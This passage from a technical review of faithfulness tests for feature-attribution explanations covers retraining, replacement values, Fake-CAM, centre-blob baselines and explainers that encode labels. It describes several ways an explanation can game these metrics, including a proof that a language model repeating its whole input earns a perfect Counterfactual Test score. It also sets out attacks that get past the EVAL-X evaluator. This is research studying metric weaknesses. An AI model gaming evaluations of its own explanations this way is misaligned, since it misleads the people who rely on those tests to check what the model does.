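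The main drawback of retraining is the computing time it takes. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every attribution method and every level of removal, so eight methods at seven levels would take 280 training runs. Rong and colleagues needed about 65 minutes on one graphics card to evaluate a single method on small CIFAR-10 images with retraining, compared with 18 seconds without it.

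Retraining also introduces a bias towards blurry heatmaps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds this bias in both ROAR and the later method of Rong and colleagues. For example, the attribution method proposed in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) did slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps, and smoothing its heatmaps closed the gap. For three other methods in the same paper, including integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

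A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other (Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10). If an attribution removes scattered pixels, a retrained network can recover much of the missing content from the surrounding pixels, but it can't do this for a solid block. By the same reasoning, Keep And Retrain should give scattered heatmaps better scores, because a thin scatter of kept pixels still gives a rough view of the whole picture.

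### Can a retrained model test an explanation of the original?

The usual objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is no longer the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that because ROAR scores a series of new models, it mainly indicates how well an attribution finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose most photographs of cows in a dataset show grass, and the original classifier relies on the grass. A faithful attribution highlights the grass. If a tester removes the grass and retrains, the new network learns to recognise the cow, so accuracy barely drops and the faithful attribution scores poorly.

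The suppression version has a worse problem, because it can favor an attribution that is wrong about the original classifier. An attribution that keeps only the cow, which that classifier ignored, gets an excellent score because the new network learns to use the cow.

Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still informative, since it shows that the removed inputs carried information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. They accept that if accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because the removed inputs may have been useless or other inputs may have carried the same information. In the second case, accuracy might hold until all of those inputs are gone too. This is a reasonable defence of highest-first removal, but it doesn't help much with suppression, where a fall counts against the explanation. Keep And Retrain can provide evidence against an attribution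 but not for it. If no network can learn the task from the kept pixels, the original model can't have managed with those pixels alone. If a new network does learn the task, the pixels contain information about the class, but we don't know whether the original model used it.

The problem remains even if the retrained network matches the original in accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out in its review of earlier work that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. The stronger replies avoid this objection by making retraining unnecessary, or by training the model to handle missing inputs before explaining it.

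### Information in the shape of the mask

Rong and colleagues took the first of these routes. They began with a flaw in retraining: the positions of the missing pixels can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so removing the highest-ranked pixels first leaves a hole on that side. A retrained network can learn to infer the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

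Their analysis uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after replacement. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask still gives about the class once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels all have one recognisable colour, the network can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information.

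They measured this effect by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from the smoothed version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, only a few points below a network given the full images. Leakage keeps accuracy high, so it should hurt an attribution in highest-first removal and help it in lowest-first removal. As expected, the smoothed version ranked last of four integrated gradients variants in the first test and first in the second.

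In suppression tests with retraining, an attribution map can score well without identifying the pixels that mattered, because the removed region can leak the class. Rong and colleagues describe a map that removes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. The map gets the best possible score because a retrained network can tell the classes apart by the shape of the gap.

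The ROAD test, short for Remove and Debias, fills in missing pixels so that the gaps are hard to spot, and it does not retrain the network. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where missing pixels touch, their values depend on each other, so the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that are exact averages.

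To check how far the two removal orders agreed, they calculated the rank correlation between the orders' rankings of eight attribution methods.

| Dataset | Retraining | Agreement with a fixed colour | Agreement with noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Food-101 | Yes | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Food-101 | No | 0.32 | −0.03 |

On CIFAR-10, the correction made two previously unrelated rankings fairly similar. It also made retraining largely unnecessary. Compared with the fixed colour, it raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining from 0.15 to 0.84 for highest-first removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for lowest-first. ROAD took 33 seconds per attribution method, about 1% of ROAR's time.

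Mask leakage can't be the whole explanation, though. A network that has never trained on masked images can't have learned what the shape of a mask implies, yet its two rankings disagreed just as badly with the fixed colour. The improvement in that row of the table probably comes from the images being less strange.

The results on Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs of dishes, are much less encouraging. With retraining, interpolation moved the correlation between the two orders' rankings from mildly negative to mildly positive. Without retraining, which is how ROAD is meant to work, the agreement disappeared. Rong and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease and suggest that the methods' curves were so close that small differences changed the ranking. They may be right, but the main improvement still comes from one dataset of very small images. Rankings with and without retraining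 agreed well on Food-101, at 0.81 for both orders, so the evidence for skipping retraining is stronger than the evidence that ROAD makes the two orders agree.

### Better replacements can still change the winner

Interpolation suits images, where neighbouring values are similar, but two words have no obvious average. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a second language model to write the replacements. They masked the top 10% of tokens, had this editor fill the gaps so that the classifier would change its answer, and masked another 10% if it didn't, up to half the text. The best attribution needs the least masking to change the answer. Only 1% to 11% of the sentences altered by the editors were out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model, and the attribution methods ranked similarly across three different editors.

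The editor produces natural text, but the text isn't neutral because it is meant to support a different answer. The editor may also exploit shortcuts in the classifier, a risk that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge. Their procedure is a form of deletion, and they did not build a version that rewrites the low-ranked words. In some cases, the procedure also showed little difference between attribution methods. For the instruction-following model on a news-classification task, none consistently beat random selection.

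Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, proposed an adversarial replacement. They alter the whole input in ten small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error, until the model performs at about chance level. The test then copies values from this altered version into the positions the attribution selects. They compared the adversarial replacement with zeroing and with an extended form of ROAD's interpolation on images, audio and recordings of brain activity, covering six types of input feature. The same attribution method scored best under zeroing and interpolation for four of the six types. The method that scored best under the adversarial replacement differed from both for all six.

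Hsieh and colleagues score a method by the area between its curves for the two removal orders, where larger is better. On audio spectrograms, plain gradients scored 0.657 with interpolation, the best of any method. With adversarial replacement, they scored 0.003, about the same as a random ranking, while ranking by the absolute value of the same gradients scored 0.427.

This is probably because each adversarial step moves every value in whichever direction worsens the model's performance, so the damage from replacing an input depends on the size of its gradient, not its sign. A signed ranking puts large positive gradients at the top and large negative ones at the bottom, so replacing inputs from either end does similar damage. Adversarial replacement therefore seems to favour rankings by gradient size almost by construction, and its result here is not clearly more trustworthy than the one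 it contradicts.

Hsieh and colleagues offer two reasons to trust this replacement. The first is that random rankings scored closer to zero with it than with the other replacements, at 0.003 or less in every domain. Zeroing reached 0.126 for time windows in brain recordings, and interpolation reached 0.088 for spectrograms. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as shown earlier, the expected gap for random rankings is zero whatever the replacement. A large gap must come from too few random rankings or from some asymmetry in how the test selects regions. An erratic replacement would make chance gaps larger, so the score is somewhat informative, but it doesn't measure how natural the inputs are.

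The other reason is that the two removal orders agreed best under adversarial replacement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type. On ImageNet, however, interpolation did better, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 for three networks, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for adversarial replacement and −0.62 to −0.31 for zeroing. Hsieh and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't prove a lack of bias, since interpolation may produce it by leaving useful information in the image. Their results do establish that zeroing is a poor default for photographs, and that a claim about the best attribution method needs to include which replacement was used.

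The same dispute applies to suppression tests on a language model's internal components. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks components, such as attention heads and individual neurons, by their contribution to an output. It tests a ranking by keeping the top k components as they are and intervening on all the others. The standard intervention is patching, which gives each low-ranked component the value it had when the model ran on a second, contrasting input. A variant sets the low-ranked components to zero.

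Switching from patching to zeroing changed how the attribution methods ranked. Gradient methods that did well with patching did much worse with zeroing, and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for language models, did much better than Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues' proposed method did well in both settings, but they trained it separately for each kind of intervention, which gave it an advantage over methods that don't learn from the test.

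Unnatural values may account for some of this. The component really produced the patched value, although the combination of values from two runs may be new, whereas it may never produce a zero. But the two interventions also measure different things. Suppose a component does the same work on both inputs, such as keeping track of grammar. Patching barely changes its value, so a ranking can safely put it last, but zeroing removes its contribution and the output may collapse.

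Patching and zeroing also differ in their endpoints. Patching every component gives the model the contrasting input's information, and the model tends to prefer that input's answer. Zeroing every component leaves it with no information about either input, and Arora and colleagues found that it then preferred the original answer about half the time. Patching therefore tests which components carry the difference between two particular inputs, while zeroing tests which components the model needs to work at all. A ranking could be right about one and wrong about the other, so using a more natural replacement wouldn't necessarily settle which attribution method is best.

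### Training the model to expect missing inputs

The remaining remedy is to train the model on inputs with gaps before explaining it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) proposed this for text classifiers. They included texts with missing words in training because, they argued, out-of-distribution tests make explanations "socially misaligned". As Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh summarise the argument, users expect an attribution to show which features the model learned to rely on, but its scores partly reflect how the model happens to respond to kinds of text it was never trained on.

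Madsen and colleagues (2024) masked random words while fine-tuning language models, so that a tester could later mask words without giving the model a kind of input it hadn't seen in training. They called the result a faithfulness measurable model. The model trained on masked inputs is the same one that people use and explain, so the method avoids the objection to ROAR, which tests a substitute model. But it only works for someone who controls the training, so an outside auditor with a finished model can't use it. A developer could also use that control to make the model respond to masked inputs in a way that suits the developer.

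An auditor with access to the model's weights can fine-tune a copy on randomly masked inputs, as F-Fidelity does (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025). Hsieh and colleagues list it among the methods that address both unnatural inputs and mask leakage. Because the masks don't depend on any explanation, they carry no information about the class, and the copy can't learn to predict the class from their shape, as a network in ROAR can. The same copy also works for every attribution method, so F-Fidelity needs far less compute than ROAR. But the auditor is still testing a substitute for the original model. A short fine-tuning run probably changes a model less than training from scratch does, and testers can check that the copy gives the same answers as the original on unmasked inputs, but it may still reach those answers in a different way.

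*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, requires this approach for any claim of faithfulness. Its definition of faithfulness, described earlier, accepts only interventions that the model's training covered. For a standard language model, this rules out zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks. If a tester blanks out words and such a model's output changes, Guide Labs would treat the change as the model's extrapolation, not as evidence about the words.

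The company built Steerling-8B to meet the condition. Training masks each token with a probability that varies between 0 and 1, so the model learns from texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. BERT, an earlier language model that also learned by filling in blanks, trained with about 15% of its tokens selected for prediction, so a suppression test that masks 90% of a text goes far beyond what it learned to handle. A model trained across the full range learns to answer from whatever tokens are visible, which is close to what the ideal score K*(m) describes.

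Meeting the condition required training a new model from scratch on 1.2 trillion tokens, and then on another 150 billion. Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That seems acceptable for a developer who wants testable explanations, but the condition would rule out nearly all ordinary masking tests on language models already in use.

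A model trained with independent random masking can still be tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Such masking can produce any pattern of gaps, but it mostly produces scattered ones. An attribution may keep one complete phrase and remove everything else, which random masking would very rarely do in a long text. Before relying on the result, a tester could measure how the model performs when only one phrase is kept, using phrases chosen without any attribution.

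## Can a map that says nothing about the model pass?

An explanation can do well on a test without containing any information about the model. The simplest way is to include everything, which always passes a test that checks only for omissions.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a definition of gaming. They study the explanations that language models write for their own answers, using two quantities: I, the effect that a change to the input has on the model's answer, and E, whether the explanation mentions the change. A metric is α-gameable if some model can score at least α on it, even with unlimited test data, while E and I are statistically independent. Independence means that knowing whether the explanation mentions a change doesn't help predict how much the change affected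 the answer.

They apply the definition to the Counterfactual Test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. The tester inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the new word, and the score is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention. They give a short proof that this test is 1-gameable.

1. Take a model that picks its answers at random, so the answer sometimes changes after an insertion.
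2. Let the model explain every answer by repeating the whole input word for word.
3. Every explanation now mentions the inserted word, so E is always 1 and the model gets a perfect score.
4. A quantity that never varies is independent of everything, so E is independent of I.

The random answers aren't essential. They only guarantee that there are some changed answers to score, and any model could use the same trick.

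The Counterfactual Test measures how often explanations mention influential words but ignores how often they mention uninfluential ones. Siegel and colleagues consider two kinds of metric that use both rates. One is the correlation between E and I, and the other is the area under a curve that plots the first rate against the second. An independent explanation scores no more than 0 on the correlation, on average in a large sample, and no more than 0.5, the minimum, on the area.

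Correlation also has a drawback, because it favours short explanations when few insertions matter. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter model. Suppose one insertion in 101 is influential. Explanations that mention every influential word and 10% of the others would get a correlation of 0.29, while explanations that mention half of the influential words and 1% of the others would get 0.40. The area measure reverses the order, with 0.95 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

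### Fake-CAM

A suppression test has the same weakness if the explanation determines how many inputs to keep. Keeping all n inputs gives K(n) = f(x), so the sufficiency loss is zero.

Average drop, a common metric for image heatmaps, works this way. The tester multiplies each pixel by its value in the heatmap, which lies between 0 and 1, and runs the model on the result. If y is the model's score for the full image and o is its score for the multiplied one, the drop is

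100 × max(0, y − o) / y

averaged over many images. Lower is better. Nothing limits how much of the image the heatmap keeps.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a heatmap to exploit this. Class activation maps (CAMs) are heatmaps made by adding up the outputs of one of a network's convolutional layers, with weights meant to reflect how much each output matters for the class. Poppi and colleagues' "Fake-CAM" ignores the class and equals 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top-left corner. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. These are their results for two of the six networks, as percentages:

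| Map | VGG-16: average drop (lower is better) | VGG-16: deletion AUC (lower) | VGG-16: insertion AUC (higher) | ResNet-50: average drop (lower) | ResNet-50: deletion AUC (lower) | ResNet-50: insertion AUC (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 0.38 | 38.06 | 38.72 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 8.61 | 13.33 | 54.16 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 12.82 | 14.10 | 53.51 |
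| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 36.72 | 10.57 | 31.36 | 15.21 | 15.21 | 52.43 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 32.99 | 17.49 | 48.48 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 11.59 | 14.95 | same as Grad-CAM | same as Grad-CAM | same as Grad-CAM |

Fake-CAM has by far the best average drop on every network. It also does well on average increase, the share of images on which the heatmap raises the model's confidence. It scores between 42% and 48%, and a real method beats it on only two networks. Its score is probably this high because changing one corner pixel raises confidence about as often as it lowers it, which puts the score close to 50%.

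### Do the curves expose it?

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels, so a map gains nothing by giving every pixel a high score. On all six networks, Fake-CAM's deletion AUC was at least twice as bad as any real method's. Its insertion AUC was the worst on five networks, but on VGG-16 it beat three of the five real methods.

The VGG-16 result seems to show a problem with those three methods more than with the insertion test. With the same replacement, random rankings get equal insertion and deletion AUCs on average, as shown earlier, and Fake-CAM's two AUCs are within 3 points of each other on every network. Its insertion AUC of 35.70 on VGG-16 is ordinary for a ranking with no information. Grad-CAM's 19.56 is strange because restoring its highest-ranked pixels first brought the prediction back more slowly than restoring pixels in an arbitrary order.

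Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels tie, so the sorting routine determines which go first. Many routines fall back on the order in which the computer stores the pixels, usually row by row. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) reports odd horizontal lines in some of its masked images and traces them to default tie-breaking among pixels with a value of 1.

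This default may affect which test a constant map fails. Removing rows from one end leaves a large intact piece of the photograph, so the model's confidence should fall slowly, giving a poor deletion score. Breaking ties at random would scatter the gaps, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that scattered gaps easily disrupt a network's predictions. In Gupta and colleagues' deletion tests, where lower scores are better, a random map scored 0.45 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, beating two published methods (0.48 and 0.58). On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.26, the best of the five maps they tried. A constant map with randomly broken ties might therefore pass a deletion test. It would be less likely to pass an insertion test, since the random map had the worst insertion score on both datasets.

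Testers can avoid the problem by adding or removing tied pixels together. The curve for a constant map then has only two points, f(b) and f(x), and its insertion and deletion AUCs both equal the average of the two.

### Fixing the keep budget

The most direct fix is to keep the same number of inputs for every explanation. *Shap-CAM* (2022) does this for average drop by limiting how many pixels in the heatmap can be positive. For text, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) averages sufficiency over the same five explanation sizes as DeYoung and colleagues. An insertion AUC covers every size. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer it, because it compares all methods at the same sizes.

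A fixed budget stops an explanation from passing by including everything. But no single budget suits every input, because one word may be enough to classify a short review, while the evidence in a medical abstract is spread over several sentences. Even with a fixed budget, the test doesn't take the sizes of the scores into account.

A test with a fixed budget can also fail to distinguish a real attribution from a worthless one. Zhao and Aletras measured how often each metric scored a real attribution above a random one for the same input, using five attribution methods and four text datasets. With fixed budgets, sufficiency did so in 34.9% of cases and comprehensiveness in 39.4%, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ties may explain part of this, since they count as failures. They are likely to be common because both metrics record any rise in confidence as a loss of zero.

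### Penalising large maps

Poppi and colleagues chose to let maps vary in size and charge them for it. Their metric, ADCC, combines three quantities, each expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1:

- average drop, as defined above
- complexity, the average value of the heatmap
- coherency, the correlation between the heatmap and a second heatmap that the same method produces for the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

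ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three after flipping the first two so that higher is better:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any one of its terms is. Fake-CAM's map leaves out only one of 224 × 224 pixels, so 1 − complexity is about 0.00002 and ADCC is about 0.00006, or 0.006%. Poppi and colleagues report 0.01%, which matches after rounding. Score-CAM, by comparison, gets 81.66% on VGG-16.

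The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) is wrong to credit coherency with giving Fake-CAM a poor score. Fake-CAM ignores the image, so it produces the same map before and after masking, and its coherency is a perfect 100%. Only the complexity term lowers its score.

That term is easy to get around. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tests "HalfCAM", a map that equals 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 makes it fainter but leaves every object in place. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

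HalfCAM's coherency is 1 and its complexity is 0.5, so its ADCC is 3 / [3 + 1/(1 − average drop)]. If fading the image doesn't lower the model's confidence, this is 0.75, about the same as the 0.75 to 0.78 that real methods get on ResNet-50. Even if confidence falls by 60%, HalfCAM scores 0.55, above Grad-CAM's 0.54 on VGG-16. A fainter constant map might score higher. A map of 0.3 everywhere would score 0.85 if it lowered confidence by 10%, which is higher than any real method in Poppi and colleagues' results.

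Scores based on ranking don't have this weakness, because a map that dims every pixel equally doesn't rank the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues found that HalfCAM scored poorly on a version of ROAD that takes the difference between the results of removing pixels in one order and in the reverse order.

The penalty can also mislead when nobody is trying to game the metric. On the two ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM had the largest average drop and the lowest coherency of the real methods. It still got the best ADCC because its maps were much smaller. If a network uses evidence from the whole image, an accurate map has to be large, which lowers its ADCC.

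### Matching how much soft masks keep

Zhao and Aletras wanted a test for text that used the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Their soft masking treats each word's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. A language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, and the test keeps each number with that probability and sets the others to zero. Soft sufficiency is then

(score on the masked text − f(b)) / (f(x) − f(b))

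where f(b) is the score when everything is zero. Higher is better, the reverse of ordinary sufficiency. The soft version of comprehensiveness removes each number with the same probability and measures the loss. These metrics ranked real attributions above random ones more often than the fixed-budget versions did, in 46.2% and 52.9% of cases, though that is still close to a coin toss.

Soft masking also brings back the problem that a fixed budget solves. An attribution that gives every word a score of 1 keeps the whole text and gets perfect soft sufficiency. In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a milder version of this bias among ordinary attribution methods, whose average scores differ widely. Their correction, π-Soft-NS, raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04 keep about one word out of three on average.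 With α = 1/2 they become 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, which keep 1.5 words, and the ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat this for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the comprehensiveness version π-Soft-NC.

The table shows how the correction changed the results for film reviews with a Llama model. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own attribution method.

| Attribution | Expected words kept, uncorrected | Soft sufficiency, uncorrected (higher is better) | π-Soft-NS (higher is better) |
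|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 19 | 0.091 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.401 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 |

After the correction, attention moves from eighth place to third and layer gradient × activation falls from third to joint last, so the amount of text kept clearly distorted the original ranking. But random scores rank second both before and after the correction. They also ranked second on average across five datasets with Llama, on both corrected metrics, and first on π-Soft-NC with Mistral, another language model.

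Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's design spreads importance over many words, so removing words at random does a lot of damage. If so, the metric measures damage but doesn't show whether an attribution found the right words. Random scores also got 2.38 on π-Soft-NC for BoolQ with Llama, which is another warning sign. A value above 1 means that masking part of the text moved the model's output further from the original than blanking all of it did, so the model was probably reacting to strange input.

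π-Soft-NS did better in their further experiments. Random scores came last on it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and with the smaller Llama and Mistral when the test kept the attention pattern from the unmasked text. On π-Soft-NC, random scores still beat at least one real method in each of these experiments. Matching the amount of text kept makes a comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee an uninformative attribution will score badly.

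### A blob in the middle of the picture

All three repairs target maps that keep too much of the image. But a small map can also score well without using the model, because photographers usually put their subject in the middle. Gupta and colleagues included a baseline heatmap that is identical for every image, brightest at the centre and fading towards the edges. They tested it on 1,000 Imagenette photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier.

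The blob had an insertion AUC of 0.74. That equals the default version of their own method and beats four of the five published methods, including gradient × input at 0.56. It also did well on the saliency metric, which crops the image to the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, enlarges the crop and computes

log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the box's share of the image and p is the model's probability for the class. Lower is better. This metric penalises large maps, so Fake-CAM would do badly on it, but the blob scored −0.97, compared with −0.85 for the best published method. Only deletion exposed it, with an AUC of 0.66, the worst in the comparison.

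A fixed budget doesn't help, because the blob selects a sensible region at any size. ADCC probably wouldn't help either. The blob never changes, so its coherency is perfect. With a complexity of 0.2 and an average drop of 30%, it would score 0.82, level with Score-CAM on VGG-16.

The blob also doesn't quite fit Siegel and colleagues' definition of gaming, because its scores are not statistically independent of what influenced the output if the subject is usually in the middle and the classifier usually relies on the subject. The blob is often roughly right, but it would be identical for a classifier that relied on the background. A high insertion score should therefore count as evidence that an attribution method reveals something about the model only if the method beats the blob.

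To check that centring was responsible, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on off-centre crops, taken from a random corner of each photograph. The blob's saliency metric went from −0.97 to 0.46, the worst of any map. Its insertion AUC fell only to 0.62, still third of seven, and a random map's fell by almost as much, from 0.45 to 0.35. Each crop kept a 180-pixel square of a 256-pixel image, so the original centre moved only about a fifth of the way across the picture, and a large subject would still overlap the blob. The blob's deletion AUC on these crops was also 0.62, equal to its insertion AUC, as with a random ranking.

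## Can an explanation pass by encoding the answer?

Some explainers are neural networks that learn which inputs to show, while a second network, the classifier, learns to predict the label from those inputs alone. Such an explainer can encode the answer, meaning that its choice of inputs gives away the label whatever those inputs contain. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. The explainer classifies a whole film review as positive or negative, then shows the classifier only a full stop for "positive" or a comma for "negative". The classifier learns this code and gets the label right from one punctuation mark. The explanation passes a sufficiency test with a keep budget of one, although a full stop is not evidence that a review is positive.

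Encoding mainly threatens tests that keep the top inputs, because the classifier then receives only the code. If a tester removes the full stop instead, the rest of the review still indicates the label, so the output hardly changes and the explanation fails a deletion test.

An ordinary suppression test is also partly protected because it runs the original model, which never learned a code in which a lone full stop means praise. The danger arises when the scoring network can learn from the explanations, either because it was trained alongside the explainer or because a tester retrained it on masked inputs, as in the experiments where a network predicted the class from the shape of the mask.

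### How an explainer learns a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that a code can be the best solution to the training problem. They study methods such as L2X and INVASE, which train the explainer and the classifier jointly to maximise the average of

log(probability of the correct label given the selected inputs) − λ × (number of selected inputs)

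where λ sets the price of each extra input. L2X uses a fixed keep budget in place of the price. Nothing in this objective depends on whether the classifier uses the values of the selected inputs or only their positions.

An explainer can encode the label in the positions of the pixels it selects. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so an explainer that selects one pixel or none can send 785 different messages, and it needs only ten, one for each digit. With two pixels it can send more than 300,000, enough to convey a degree of confidence as well as a label. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected inputs selects at most one. When they limited L2X to one pixel, its classifier identified 96.0% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8%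 for a network that received the whole image.

Joint training can also produce explanations that hide an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A heart scan is informative when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful when troponin is normal. If the explainer selects the image this way, the classifier can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The explanation then omits troponin even though every prediction depends on it. This is harder to spot than the punctuation code because the selected image is relevant to the prediction.

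### A separate evaluator

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. During training, a coin toss decides whether to keep or mask each feature. The tosses are independent of the label, so the network can't learn to infer the label from which features are masked. An ideal evaluator would output K*(m), the average over natural inputs that share the kept values, but computed with the true label instead of the model's output.

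The tester then gives EVAL-X only the inputs that the explainer selected and compares EVAL-X's accuracy with the accuracy of the explainer's own classifier. If EVAL-X is much less accurate, this suggests that the explainer is encoding the answer. The same evaluator works for every explainer, so the test avoids the computation and mask leakage of retraining. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also notes these drawbacks of retraining.

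These are the results on handwritten digits. BASE-X is a joint method that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison. REAL-X is the explainer they propose. Its classifier learns from random masks, as EVAL-X does.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own classifier | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

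L2X falls almost to the level of random guessing. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, the classifiers of the three joint methods were right at least 73% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 52% to 54%.

The figure for L2X is not fully reliable. During EVAL-X's training, a coin toss decides whether to keep each of an image's 784 pixels. About half remain, so EVAL-X practically never trains on an image with only one pixel left. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separate models, one for every subset of 11 inputs, and its scores were only slightly lower. But with so few inputs, every subset comes up often during training, so the comparison doesn't test EVAL-X on rare subsets. Still, it's hard to see how one background pixel could identify a digit, so L2X seems to be encoding the answer.

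EVAL-X was much less sensitive to the omission of inputs like troponin. In one artificial dataset, one input determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X always selected that input when it should have, but L2X did so in only 24.3% of those cases. EVAL-X still gave them almost equal scores, 68.4% for L2X and 68.6% for REAL-X. L2X's own classifier scored 67.1%, so comparing it with EVAL-X showed no drop that would have indicated a problem.

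### Choosing words the evaluator already knows

Hsia and colleagues showed that an explainer can get past EVAL-X without a private code by choosing inputs that the evaluator already associates with the label.

1. For each word or word fragment (token) in the training reviews, compute how often it appears in positive reviews and how often in negative ones.
2. Run the classifier on a new review to get its predicted label.
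3. From the tokens in that review, select the ones with the highest ratio of frequency under the predicted label to frequency under the other label.

The attack uses nothing about the classifier except its prediction. If one classifier relied on adjectives and another on a star rating in the last sentence, the attack would produce identical explanations for both whenever they predicted the same label.

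Jethani and colleagues did not say how large a drop counts as sharp, so Hsia and colleagues set the limit at 10%. On film reviews, the classifier's accuracy was 92.5%, and EVAL-X reached 83.7% with ten-token explanations, just inside the limit. The test set has 200 reviews, so one or two more errors might have reversed that result. But accuracy rose with longer explanations until it matched the classifier's. The attack also passed at every length from 10 to 100 tokens on AUROC, which measures how well the evaluator's scores separate positive from negative reviews.

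EVAL-X can be defended here, because it tests whether the selected values predict the label, and a word like "superb", unlike a full stop, is real evidence that a review is positive. However, a long review usually contains both praise and complaints, and the attack shows the evaluator only whichever agrees with the prediction. The evaluator therefore recovers the predicted label even if the classifier used none of the selected words.

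In the second attack, the attacker takes the predicted label and queries EVAL-X to find any single token in the review that makes EVAL-X output that label. If every review contains such a token, EVAL-X's accuracy equals the classifier's. This undermines the result on digits, where EVAL-X detected a one-pixel explanation because L2X had chosen the pixel without regard to EVAL-X.

Most attackers wouldn't have the evaluator's weights, but they could train copies, because the procedure is simple and uses the classifier's own training data. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and selected tokens by majority vote. The resulting explanations passed on AUROC at every length, but they passed on accuracy only at 50 tokens or more. So the simple word count was the more effective attack for anyone without access to the real evaluator.

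### A formal definition

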